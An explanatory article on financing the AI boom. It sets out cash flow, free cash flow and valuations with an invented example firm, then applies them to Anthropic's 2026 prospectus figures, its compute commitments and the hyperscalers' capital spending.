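# Cash Revenue and Paper Valuations in the AI Boom

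## Cash, paper value and the accounts that tell them apart

The AI boom is the surge of investment in artificial intelligence that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the money goes on data centres, where companies train AI models and run them for customers, and on the specialised chips inside them. Five American companies build most of the data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta and Oracle. In June 2026 they were on pace to invest more than $1 trillion in AI across 2025 and 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own. The BIS warned that this spending was already outpacing the companies' earnings and that some were borrowing to cover the gap.

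The money for the AI boom comes from customers who pay for AI services, profits that companies redirect into chips from older businesses such as advertising and online retail, investors who buy new shares, and borrowing. Sometimes a company hands over its own shares instead of money. Sceptics point to the shares and call the boom a paper bubble, while believers point to the paying customers. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because a company can have fast-growing revenue, an enormous loss, plenty of cash and a valuation close to a trillion dollars in the same six months, as Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did in the first half of 2026.

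### One company's year

Tarn is an invented company that runs AI models on its own computers and charges other businesses to use them. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that Tarn pays no tax and takes out its only loan on the last day of the year, so it owes no interest yet.

*What is an income statement?*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defines *revenue* as the value of what a company sells in a period. Tarn delivers $100m of services, so its revenue is $100m, even though some customers have yet to pay. *Profit*, or net income, is what remains after expenses. Tarn pays $70m for staff, electricity and software. It also bought $100m of computers the year before and expects them to last five years, so it counts $20m of their cost as an expense this year. Accountants call this charge for wear depreciation. Tarn's profit is 100 − 70 − 20, or $10m.

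*Operating cash flow* is the cash that the business itself brings in, after running costs and before investment. Customers still owe Tarn $5m at the end of the year, so they have paid $95m. Tarn has paid out $70m, which leaves $25m. Accountants usually reach the same number by starting with the $10m profit, adding back the $20m of depreciation (no money left the company for it this year) and subtracting the $5m that customers still owe. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) also distinguishes making a profit from generating cash. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 7 Statement of Cash Flows*, used in many countries outside the United States, describes operating cash flow as a key sign of whether a business can repay loans and invest "without recourse to external sources of financing".

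*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tarn buys $90m of new computers. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, so Tarn's is $25m − $90m = −$65m. Tarn has made a profit and collected more from customers than it spent on running the business, but the cash left over was $65m less than it invested. Free cash flow figures need some care because companies choose how to calculate them. The SEC's staff, in guidance that PwC reproduces, describe the calculation above as the usual one but warn that the measure has no uniform definition.

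Anthropic's accounts show how far profit and cash can differ. According to Tully's (2026) summary of its prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the company had revenue of $16.3bn and a net loss of $80bn in the first half of 2026. Most of that loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's shares did, and the company had to book the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. Operating cash flow was $3.93bn and capital expenditure was $482m, which left free cash flow of about $3.45bn.

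Even with the notes set aside, whether the company is profitable depends on the measure. Tully gives adjusted operating income of $1.62bn for the half year, which excludes the cost of paying staff in shares. Sacra, a research firm, gives an operating loss of $1.26bn for the first nine months.

Anthropic's capital expenditure is small because it rents most of its computing, and that rent is mostly a running cost, already deducted from operating cash flow. A lab that bought its own chips would have higher operating cash flow and far higher capital expenditure. Comparing the two on operating cash flow alone makes the lab that owns its chips look better than it should, so free cash flow is the fairer measure.

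### Where the cash came from and where it went

Tarn has to cover its $65m shortfall somehow. It sells new shares to investors for $60m and borrows $30m. It also buys a small stake in a software firm for $8m and pays its owners a $2m dividend. Every dollar that came in either went out again or sits in the bank, which gives an equation that holds for any company in any year:

**cash from operations + shares sold for cash + net borrowing = capital expenditure + stakes and companies bought for cash + payouts + change in cash held**

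Net borrowing is new loans minus repayments, and payouts are dividends plus what a company spends buying back its own shares. "Cash held" here includes short-term investments such as government bills. The equation leaves out small items, such as the effect of exchange rates on money held abroad.

| Cash in | $m | Cash out or kept | $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 25 | Capital expenditure | 90 |
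| Shares sold for cash | 60 | Stakes and companies bought for cash | 8 |
| Net borrowing | 30 | Payouts | 2 |
| | | Change in cash held | 15 |
| Total | 115 | Total | 115 |

In *The Evolution of Corporate Uses of Cash Flow*, the economists Chang, Opie and colleagues use a more detailed version of the same identity to study how firms fund their spending. For instance, they list loan repayments and new loans separately, and count changes in unpaid bills and inventory as a separate use of cash. They report that internally generated cash supplied between 67% and over 90% of the funds of American nonfinancial firms from 1990 to 2020. Tarn's share is 25 out of 115, or 22%. A young company that is building quickly will often have a share this low, so the figure doesn't prove that Tarn is in trouble, but Tarn can carry out its investment plans only while outsiders keep funding it. Chang and colleagues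 also found that firms increasingly used share sales as a substitute for their own cash. In 2019 the average firm used almost 30 cents more of each extra dollar of cash flow to reduce its reliance on selling shares than it did in 1988.

The identity doesn't show which dollar of funding paid for which purchase. The SEC's *Anatomy of a statement of cash flows* gives the example of a firm that, in one year, makes $445,050 from operations, spends $185,000 on equipment and borrows a net $149,000. It could have paid for the equipment twice over without borrowing, so the loan only added to its bank balance. A bond sale by a rich company may therefore be weak evidence that it needed the money, and the calculation has to include the change in its cash.

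The IASB standard keeps some large transactions out of the cash flow statement. If Tarn took over a rival and paid with newly created shares, no money would move, so the deal would not appear there. The same applies when a company acquires an asset through a lease. Companies must disclose these transactions elsewhere in their accounts, so a reader who looks only at cash can miss a takeover worth billions or a data centre on a long lease.

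### What a valuation is

A *valuation* is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Tarn raised its $60m by selling 6 million new shares at $10 each, which brought its total to 60 million shares and its valuation to $600m. That valuation also prices the other 54 million shares at $10 each, though nobody sold them that day. Tarn received $60m in cash, and no account holds the remaining $540m.

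The $60m, though, is as real as money from customers. If the investors were too hopeful and Tarn's shares sell for $5 a year later, its valuation drops to $300m and the investors have lost half of what they put in, on paper. Tarn still has the computers it bought with their money, and they cannot ask for a refund because they bought ordinary shares. Tarn must still repay its lender the $30m with interest, whatever the shares are worth. The fall affects Tarn when it next needs money, because it must now sell 12 million shares instead of 6 million to raise another $60m, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller stake. If nobody will buy the shares at any price, Tarn has to stop building.

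Cash is an even smaller share of valuation at the top of the market. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65bn from private investors, less than 7% of its $965bn valuation, according to the Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3bn at $83 a share, and Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, puts the valuation at $1.5 trillion. The cash paid for shares in the offering was therefore about 5% of the valuation. Under the terms of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing holders could also sell some of their shares in the offering,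 and the money from those sales goes to them, not to the company.

On the first day the price touched $114.99, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and by mid-afternoon it was back to around $95. These swings of hundreds of billions of dollars in valuation did not change Anthropic's bank balance, because the buyers were paying other shareholders.

### Three separate questions

Much of the argument over the boom runs together three questions that need different evidence.

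Applying the identity above to a company's published accounts shows where the money it spends comes from, and the sources have been changing. The BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026), published in January, predicted that the scale of investment would push firms from operating cash flow towards debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a November estimate by the Bank of England that AI-related bond sales by the large cloud companies would more than double in 2026 to exceed $305bn, around 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings.

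Chipmakers and cloud companies have taken stakes in the labs that develop the most advanced AI models, and the labs have then committed to buying chips or computing power from them. To tell whether a supplier's sales depend on money it gave the buyer, a reader has to follow the money through both companies' accounts. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS has complained that companies often disclose the terms of such deals poorly.

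*Do future cash flows justify the share price?* The answer depends on a forecast. In January the BIS judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but it thought the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. It also noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt market prices.

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Tarn gets 78% of its funds from outsiders, so it is far from funding itself. But if the new computers soon bring in $60m of free cash flow a year, its $600m valuation will be only ten times that, and the investors who looked reckless will have bought at a low price.

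Suppose that $40m of the $60m Tarn raised came from the chipmaker that sold it the $90m of computers. The chipmaker may have no debt and earn enough to pay for its factories several times over, but $40m of its sales depended on its own investment in Tarn. Its free cash flow is the same as if Tarn had raised the $40m elsewhere, because free cash flow subtracts capital expenditure but not purchases of stakes in other companies. The identity therefore lists stakes separately.

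A company can be overpriced even when its accounts are sound. Imagine an old software firm that makes $50m a year from operations, spends $20m on equipment, borrows nothing and lends its customers nothing. If enthusiastic investors bid its valuation up to $10bn, they are paying 333 times its free cash flow of $30m. Its shareholders will probably lose most of their money unless it grows at an extraordinary rate.

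Commentators tend to mix these three questions up. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes the economist Paul Krugman on the worry that some AI revenue is the same money going round in circles. That worry is about suppliers and buyers, and it could be right about a few deals even if the large cloud companies could still easily afford their data centres. In July 2026, the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul expressed concern about the boom's size, its debt and its circular share stakes in a single sentence, quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. In Rungcharoenkitkul's study, the three are connected because companies racing for a few dominant positions commit too much too early, and debt and circular deals leave them more exposed if revenue disappoints. Measuring the boom requires separate answers to the three questions, but a bad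 answer to any of them can make the others worse in a slump.

### From chipmaker to customer

The companies form a chain, most of which Smith describes. Chipmakers sell to cloud providers, and cloud providers sell computing to AI companies. Nvidia designs the chips. Microsoft buys them and installs them in data centres. Anthropic rents computing from Microsoft, among others, and sells access to Claude. The customer at the end of the chain might be a business whose programmers write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The chain is less simple in practice, because specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave also rent out Nvidia's chips and, according to Tully, Anthropic has begun to buy some chips for itself.

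Adding up revenue along the supply chain counts some of the same money more than once. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6bn and computing costs of $5.6bn, or roughly 48 cents per dollar of revenue. Much of that $5.6bn was also revenue for its suppliers, and the part they paid to chipmakers became revenue a third time.

Timing causes a second distortion. When a cloud company pays $100m for chips that will last five years, the chipmaker books $100m of sales at once, while the buyer books a $20m expense each year. As long as purchases keep rising, the chain's combined profits exceed its combined cash flow.

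Only end customers put money in without getting a share, a bond or a promise of repayment in exchange, and everyone else's return eventually depends on them. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026. Sacra attributes $26.1bn, or 74% of revenue, to that group and the rest to about 40 million smaller customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has signed long contracts to pay for computing, while its customers can leave whenever they like.

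## What customers pay the AI labs, and what the labs have promised to spend

Anthropic first published detailed finances on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its share sale. A week later it amended the filing to add third-quarter results. OpenAI, its main rival, has published nothing comparable, so most of what outsiders can check about the business of selling AI models comes from Anthropic.

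### Anthropic's revenue, costs and cash

Anthropic began selling commercially in 2023 and had revenue of $41m that year, $386m in 2024 and $4.59bn in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Its revenue in the first three months of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025. The table compares revenue with the operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business and excludes the revaluation of the convertible notes. The results for 2024 and 2025 come from a draft of the filing that Reuters saw, as summarised by Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, and those for the third quarter come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

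| Period | Revenue, $bn | Operating result, $bn | Cash and short-term investments at the end, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | – |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | 20.3 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | – |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 | 131.7 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | 146.6, including an unused credit line |

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, even though revenue grew by almost half. The company's two main reasons, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, were $5.0bn of spending on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and a $2.0bn non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn, or 8% of revenue. The case for excluding that charge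 does not extend to the short-term computing, which Anthropic needed to run the business. The company's own adjusted operating profit, which also leaves out staff pay in shares, was $2.46bn, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% the quarter before.

Serving customers accounts for the smaller part of a lab's computing bill. Kahn puts the cost of answering their requests at $2.4bn in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue. Most of the remaining bill goes on research and on developing new models. For a lab that has to keep up with its rivals, research is close to a running cost. The lab could stop developing new models and become very profitable, as optimists infer, only if its customers stayed when a rival released something better. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect them to stay. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company told investors it would lose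 to its rivals unless it managed to use its AI to build better AI.

Anthropic had an operating cash inflow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026, compared with an outflow of $1.5bn in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). It still had an operating loss of $0.7bn in the first half of 2026. Staff pay in shares, which counts as an expense but uses no cash, accounts for about $2.2bn of the $4.6bn difference between the cash inflow and the loss.

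Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose by $111bn in the six months to June 2026, but only about $3.45bn of that, or 3%, came from free cash flow. Outside investors supplied nearly all the rest. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has spent very little of their money. It had raised $141.1bn by the end of June and still held $131.7bn, so over its whole history it had spent less than $10bn more than it earned. That is a remarkable record for a company of its size, but most of its computing contracts had not yet fallen due.

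Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it added $5.4bn of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8bn in the second. According to Nolan, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the third-quarter figure by about $600m. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, along with customers' complaints about how one model handled their data, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If the weaker models were the main cause, customers were buying more AI from other companies, while Anthropic still had to pay for its own computers.

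### What can flatter a lab's revenue

A run rate takes the revenue of a recent month or quarter and multiplies it up to a year. When Anthropic (2026) announced its funding round in May, it gave a run rate of more than $47bn. Its accounts now show that second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $46.2bn, so the claim was sound as arithmetic. But revenue for the twelve months to September 2026, which included another quarter of growth, was only $35.3bn. Similarly, the company's run rate had passed $9bn by January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, when it had just finished a year with revenue of $4.6bn. A run rate can even understate the next twelve months' revenue if a company is growing fast, but it is a mistake to treat it as revenue that customers have already agreed to pay.

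Revenue from sales through a partner also depends on the accounting method. Suppose a business buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon's cloud marketplace and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented fee). Anthropic can book the sale gross, as $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, or net, as $80 of revenue. Profit and cash are the same either way, but revenue is 25% higher under the gross method. Anthropic books these sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (2026), from the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Nolan reports. If the fee really were 20%, net booking would cut total revenue by almost a tenth. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year would still be clear, but a difference of that size could easily reverse the order of two labs with similar revenue that use different methods.

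Anthropic depends on a few large buyers, though less than it did. Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Dina. In the first nine months of 2026 the top five brought in about 25%, or roughly $8.3bn. They averaged $1.7bn each, so losing one would cost Anthropic about 5% of its revenue. About 250 customers each spent more than $10m in a year, and more than 1,900 spent over $1m.

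Anthropic may also lose some revenue by turning customers away. It estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That is $1.7bn to $2.3bn of its nine-month revenue of $33.2bn.

Outsiders cannot measure how many customers depend on investors' money. A start-up might raise $50m, spend $20m of it on Claude and sell its own product for $5m. In Anthropic's accounts, that $20m looks the same as $20m from a profitable bank, but it will stop when investors stop funding the start-up. Anthropic groups its customer counts by how much customers spend, which doesn't show where they got the money.

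In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8bn of future revenue under contract, Kahn reports, which is less than it earned in the second quarter alone. Usage fees made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions the rest. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, offering lower prices in return for a minimum spend. A lab that does this gives up some revenue now to make later revenue safer.

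### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic has far less freedom with its own suppliers. Its contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, called compute commitments, often include a minimum purchase that it must pay for even if it leaves the computers idle. Under its deal with Google, Anthropic owes the difference if it spends less than it promised.

Published totals for these commitments range from $475bn to $895bn. The first public figure, from the draft filing that Reuters saw in late September, was at least $518bn over a decade with six partners. It included $111.1bn with Google, $110bn with Amazon, $31.4bn with Microsoft and $161.2bn of equipment leases tied to the chipmaker Broadcom. The table of contractual obligations was blank in the public filing of 26 October (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*), so readers had to add up the contracts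 themselves. The amended filing of 2 November gave a total.

| Count | Total, $bn | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft filing, reported 28–29 September | 518 | Six partners, over about ten years |
| Kahn, 26 October | at least 475 | Cloud contracts only |
| Kahn, 26 October | up to 750 | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| Mowshowitz, 28 October | about 800 | All commitments he found in the October filing |
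| Amended filing, 2 November | 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

Newer contracts explain part of the difference. The Google commitment alone grew from $111.1bn in the draft to $121.3bn in November. Differences in what each total includes seem to matter more. Kahn's two totals imply about $275bn of chip leases, against $161bn in the draft, and the November figure also includes leases that have not started yet. The $895.4bn total excludes other Anthropic contracts with no fixed dollar amount, which the company estimates could cost another $150bn to $175bn as suppliers deliver the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

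About $213.8bn of Anthropic's total commitments, or 24%, is in arrangements that one party or another can terminate or that begin only if certain conditions are met. The remaining $682bn or so is much harder to escape. Under its flexible deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX, for example, Anthropic pays $1.25bn a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The exit clause protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take the computers back when demand is strong and replacements are expensive.

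EconoTimes reports that $69.8bn of the bills falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and about $447.5bn by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. If the 2030 figure includes the first year's $69.8bn, payments average about $116bn a year over the following three and a quarter years.

Anthropic's third quarter is the best illustration of why a company would sign contracts like these when its own customers can leave. Anthropic was short of capacity, bought $5bn of it at short notice and paid a premium that helped to wipe out its operating profit. It expects to replace those purchases with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it dedicated to Anthropic alone. Long contracts lower the cost of each unit of computing, but they also fix a cost that would otherwise rise and fall with sales. A lab with $100 of revenue, $50 of computing costs and $35 of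 other costs makes a profit of $15. If its revenue falls by 30%, it breaks even if it can cut its computing costs in proportion, but loses $15 if it still has to pay the full $50.

### Yearly commitments against yearly revenue

It is fairer to compare a year's revenue with the $69.8bn due over the next year than with the full $895bn, which is spread over nearly two decades and makes the commitments look impossible. The result depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. Cape Fear Advisors made two projections of next year's revenue, a low one that carries the third quarter's slowdown forward and a high one that uses the slowest of eight growth rates in Anthropic's earlier results.

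| Measure of a year's revenue | Revenue, $bn | $69.8bn as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, twelve months to September 2026 | 35.3 | 198% |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | 67.8 | 103% |
| Cape Fear Advisors, slowdown continues | about 82 | 85% |
| Cape Fear Advisors, slowest of the earlier growth rates | about 193 | 36% |

Anthropic's commitments for the coming year are therefore about twice its revenue for the past year and roughly equal to its current run rate. In the second quarter, its only profitable one so far, computing cost 48% of revenue. For $69.8bn to be 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $145bn over the year, a little more than twice its current run rate. At $116bn a year, the average bill from late 2027 to 2030, it would need about $242bn a year. These estimates are rough, because payments and expenses don't fall in exactly the same months and Anthropic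 will probably buy some computing beyond its commitments. But customers' current level of spending would not be enough to keep computing at the second quarter's share of revenue.

Anthropic doubled its revenue in a few months in the spring and may well double it again within a year. If it doesn't, the $146.6bn of cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September would cover the first year's commitments twice over, even before its share sale in November. Some suppliers are also helping to finance their own contracts. Broadcom, for instance, is providing up to $42bn through notes that cover chip rent and add 9% interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A cash shortage in 2027 therefore looks unlikely. The risk lies in 2028 and later, when the yearly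 commitments are larger and the cash and credit could be gone if revenue has fallen short.

### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a share listing, according to the data firm PitchBook (2026). In late October 2026, Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, put the listing in 2027. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, its figures come from its own announcements and from reporters who have seen what it tells investors, and outsiders cannot check how it counts revenue or what it leaves out.

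CNBC's *OpenAI resets spending expectations* (February 2026) reported that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1bn in 2025 and a cash outflow of about $8bn. Its revenue was almost three times Anthropic's for the same year. When OpenAI closed a $122bn funding round at the end of March 2026, it announced that revenue had reached $2bn a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.6bn a month in that quarter. The two companies were therefore close enough in size in early 2026 that a difference in whether they book revenue gross or net could affect which ranks higher.

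OpenAI's commitments are less clear than Anthropic's. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect around $600bn of computing spending by 2030. Much of the larger figure was presumably planned capacity that OpenAI was not bound to buy, though that is a guess without seeing its contracts. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, $600bn comes to $120bn a year, five times OpenAI's revenue run rate of $24bn in March. This ratio is far higher than Anthropic's, but the two are not really comparable, because OpenAI's divides the yearly average of a long-term spending target by revenue from early 2026, while Anthropic's divides one year's signed contracts by revenue from six months later, after a burst of growth. The OpenAI calculation would have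 given an alarmingly high ratio for Anthropic too if it had been done in March.

### Whether customers earn a return

All of this depends on businesses continuing to buy AI, which they will do only if it is worth more to them than it costs. One piece of evidence is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which Rijo reports was about 900% in September 2026. This means that a group of customers from a year earlier was spending about nine times as much as it had then, counting those who left as zero. Total revenue rose about twelvefold over the same period, so if the ratio holds for the whole customer base, customers from a year earlier account for nearly three-quarters of current sales.

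This evidence is stronger because customers are free to leave. A business that could stop paying next month but instead multiplies its bill by nine has probably found a use for the product, whereas one locked into a five-year contract has to keep paying regardless. Retention shows that customers want more AI. The most obvious explanation is that they earn a return on it, but some may be experimenting with budgets that their managers will cut later, and some are spending investors' money.

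Surveys have been much less encouraging. The most quoted, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project, found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of about 300 public AI projects. That is a small base for such a precise figure, and the study counted a project as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profits soon after its pilot phase. A tool that saves each employee an hour a week would usually fail that test. In McKinsey's larger survey, *The state of AI in 2025*, 39% of nearly 2,000 respondents reported some effect on their company's operating profit, and most of those put the effect at less than 5%.

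*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence because it draws on established business surveys of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

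Studies that measure people's work directly give mixed results. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the biggest gains among novices. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. By February 2026 METR had follow-up data that suggested a speed-up, but it considered the estimate unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become more useful, though developers can misjudge this, as they did in the 2025 trial.

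These findings conflict with Anthropic's revenue less than they seem to. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4bn in the third quarter of 2025 to $17bn in the same quarter a year later, so most of the research describes a time before most of the spending, when the tools were weaker. The $35bn of revenue it had over the past year is also only about a tenth of one per cent of American output, which is roughly $30 trillion. A gain of that size would cover everything its customers spent, and hardly any executive would notice it in a survey. Even $145bn, the revenue that would bring next year's commitments down to a comfortable share, is about half of one per cent of output. If the executives' forecast of 1.4% came true across the whole American economy, it would be worth about $420bn a year.

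Even if customers get all of that value, the labs could still fall short, because competition limits how much they can charge for it. Businesses can switch from Claude to OpenAI's models or to cheaper ones, and Anthropic has had to cut prices while it was short of computing capacity. A price war would raise customers' returns but make it much harder for the labs to pay their suppliers, because their computing bills are fixed.

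## How the large technology companies pay for data centres

Most of the labs' computing bills go to the large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, which pay for buildings and chips before they collect any rent. They could easily afford this a few years ago. Their annual reports for the 2023 financial year show combined capital expenditure of about $149bn, or about 41% of their $363bn operating cash flow. The share rose to about 48% in 2024. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the five companies' capital expenditure at more than $400bn in 2025 and projects more than $800bn in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The research firm Arete expects capital expenditure to take nearly all of that cash flow in 2026, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*.

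As a group, the companies earn roughly enough to pay for this year's building, with little or nothing left for dividends, stakes in other companies or loan repayments. Some are much further than others from covering their spending with their earnings.

### Amazon and Alphabet

Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3bn and free cash flow of minus $42.4bn for the twelve months to September 2026. It calculates free cash flow by subtracting purchases of property and equipment, net of incentives and proceeds from asset sales, from operating cash flow. Net capital expenditure was therefore $210.7bn, and operating cash flow covered 80% of it. In the previous twelve months, operating cash flow was $130.7bn and net capital expenditure was $115.9bn, which left $14.8bn. Operating cash flow grew by 29% between the two periods, while net capital expenditure grew by 82%.

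Amazon's cloud business made $17.8bn of the company's $28.1bn operating profit in the third quarter, more than its online shop and other businesses combined. Some of that profit comes from renting computers to AI labs, which pay partly with money they raised by selling shares to investors, so the 80% probably includes some of that money.

Alphabet looks similar over a single quarter. From July to September 2026, its operations brought in $42.3bn, which covered 82% of the $51.4bn it spent on property and equipment (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet also raised $41.1bn by selling $28.7bn of notes, a type of bond, and $12.4bn of shares. That was about four and a half times the $9.1bn shortfall. The remaining $32bn was available for dividends, repaying older debt, buying stakes or adding to the bank balance, so the amount raised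 is not evidence that outsiders paid for most of Alphabet's data centres.

The quarter also makes Alphabet's position look worse than it is. Its operating profit rose by 30%, but its operating cash flow fell by 13%, mainly because of timing. Customers owed it more, it paid more tax, and it built up inventory, which may include the AI chip systems that it now sells to other companies. Changes of this kind absorbed $17.4bn of cash, whereas a year earlier they had released $3.8bn. The result improves over longer periods:

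| Period to September 2026 | Operating cash flow, $bn | Capital expenditure, $bn | Share covered by operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 42.3 | 51.4 | 82% |
| Nine months | 127.1 | 132.0 | 96% |
| Twelve months | 179.5 | 159.8 | 112% |

But the longer periods include quarters when Alphabet was building less, and its spending has risen every quarter for more than a year. To meet its 2026 plan, it must spend another $63bn to $73bn in the fourth quarter. If operations bring in $42bn again, they will cover only 58% to 67% of that.

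In the third quarter, Alphabet's own cash covered four-fifths of its building costs, and it sold more than twice as much debt as equity. Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), wrote that Alphabet was now funding its building "with shareholders’ money instead of its own cash". This is too strong for the third quarter but fits the whole year better. In June Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8bn by selling shares, including $10bn to the investment group Berkshire Hathaway. That would nearly pay for the $96.3bn it spent on property and equipment in the second and third quarters together. Alphabet expects to spend $300bn in 2027, up from about $200bn this year.

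### Microsoft, Meta and Oracle

The table gives the latest results for all five companies. Operating cash flow for Meta and Oracle is the sum of their free cash flow and capital expenditure, assuming they calculate free cash flow in the usual way.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow, $bn | Capital expenditure, $bn | Free cash flow, $bn | Share covered by operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
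| Amazon | Twelve months to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 80% |
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 82% |
| Oracle | June–August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 81% |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 94% |
| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | – | 45.2 | Positive | Over 100% |

Microsoft is the only one of the five that still pays for everything itself. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reports in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) that Microsoft's capital expenditure rose by 30% to $45.2bn, less than analysts had forecast, and that its free cash flow remained positive. Microsoft also returned $10.2bn to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, according to its *FY27 Q1* results, money it could have spent on data centres. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects capital expenditure of more than $50bn next quarter and about $170bn over the year, 陆 (2026) reports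 in *微软最新财报出炉*.

*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow fell to minus $2.1bn in the third quarter, from $10.6bn a year earlier, and that its capital expenditure rose from $19.4bn to $34.9bn. Operating cash flow grew by only about 9%. Meta also sold shares in October, and *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), from the newsletter Second Order by TKN, puts the sale at $35bn, part of a $60bn plan.

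Oracle's 81% is the least reliable figure in the table. The company had revenue of $19.35bn in the quarter and debt of $125bn, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on CNBC. Its implied operating cash flow of $23.1bn is larger than its revenue, which is possible only if Oracle collected a lot of cash early or paid bills late. The most likely explanation is that customers paid in advance. Oracle told analysts that it had signed more than $30bn of new AI contracts that needed no extra capital, because customers were paying in advance or bringing their own hardware, as 龙 reports in *甲骨文电话会*. It plans capital expenditure of $90bn to $95bn this financial year, but net cash spending of no more than $70bn.

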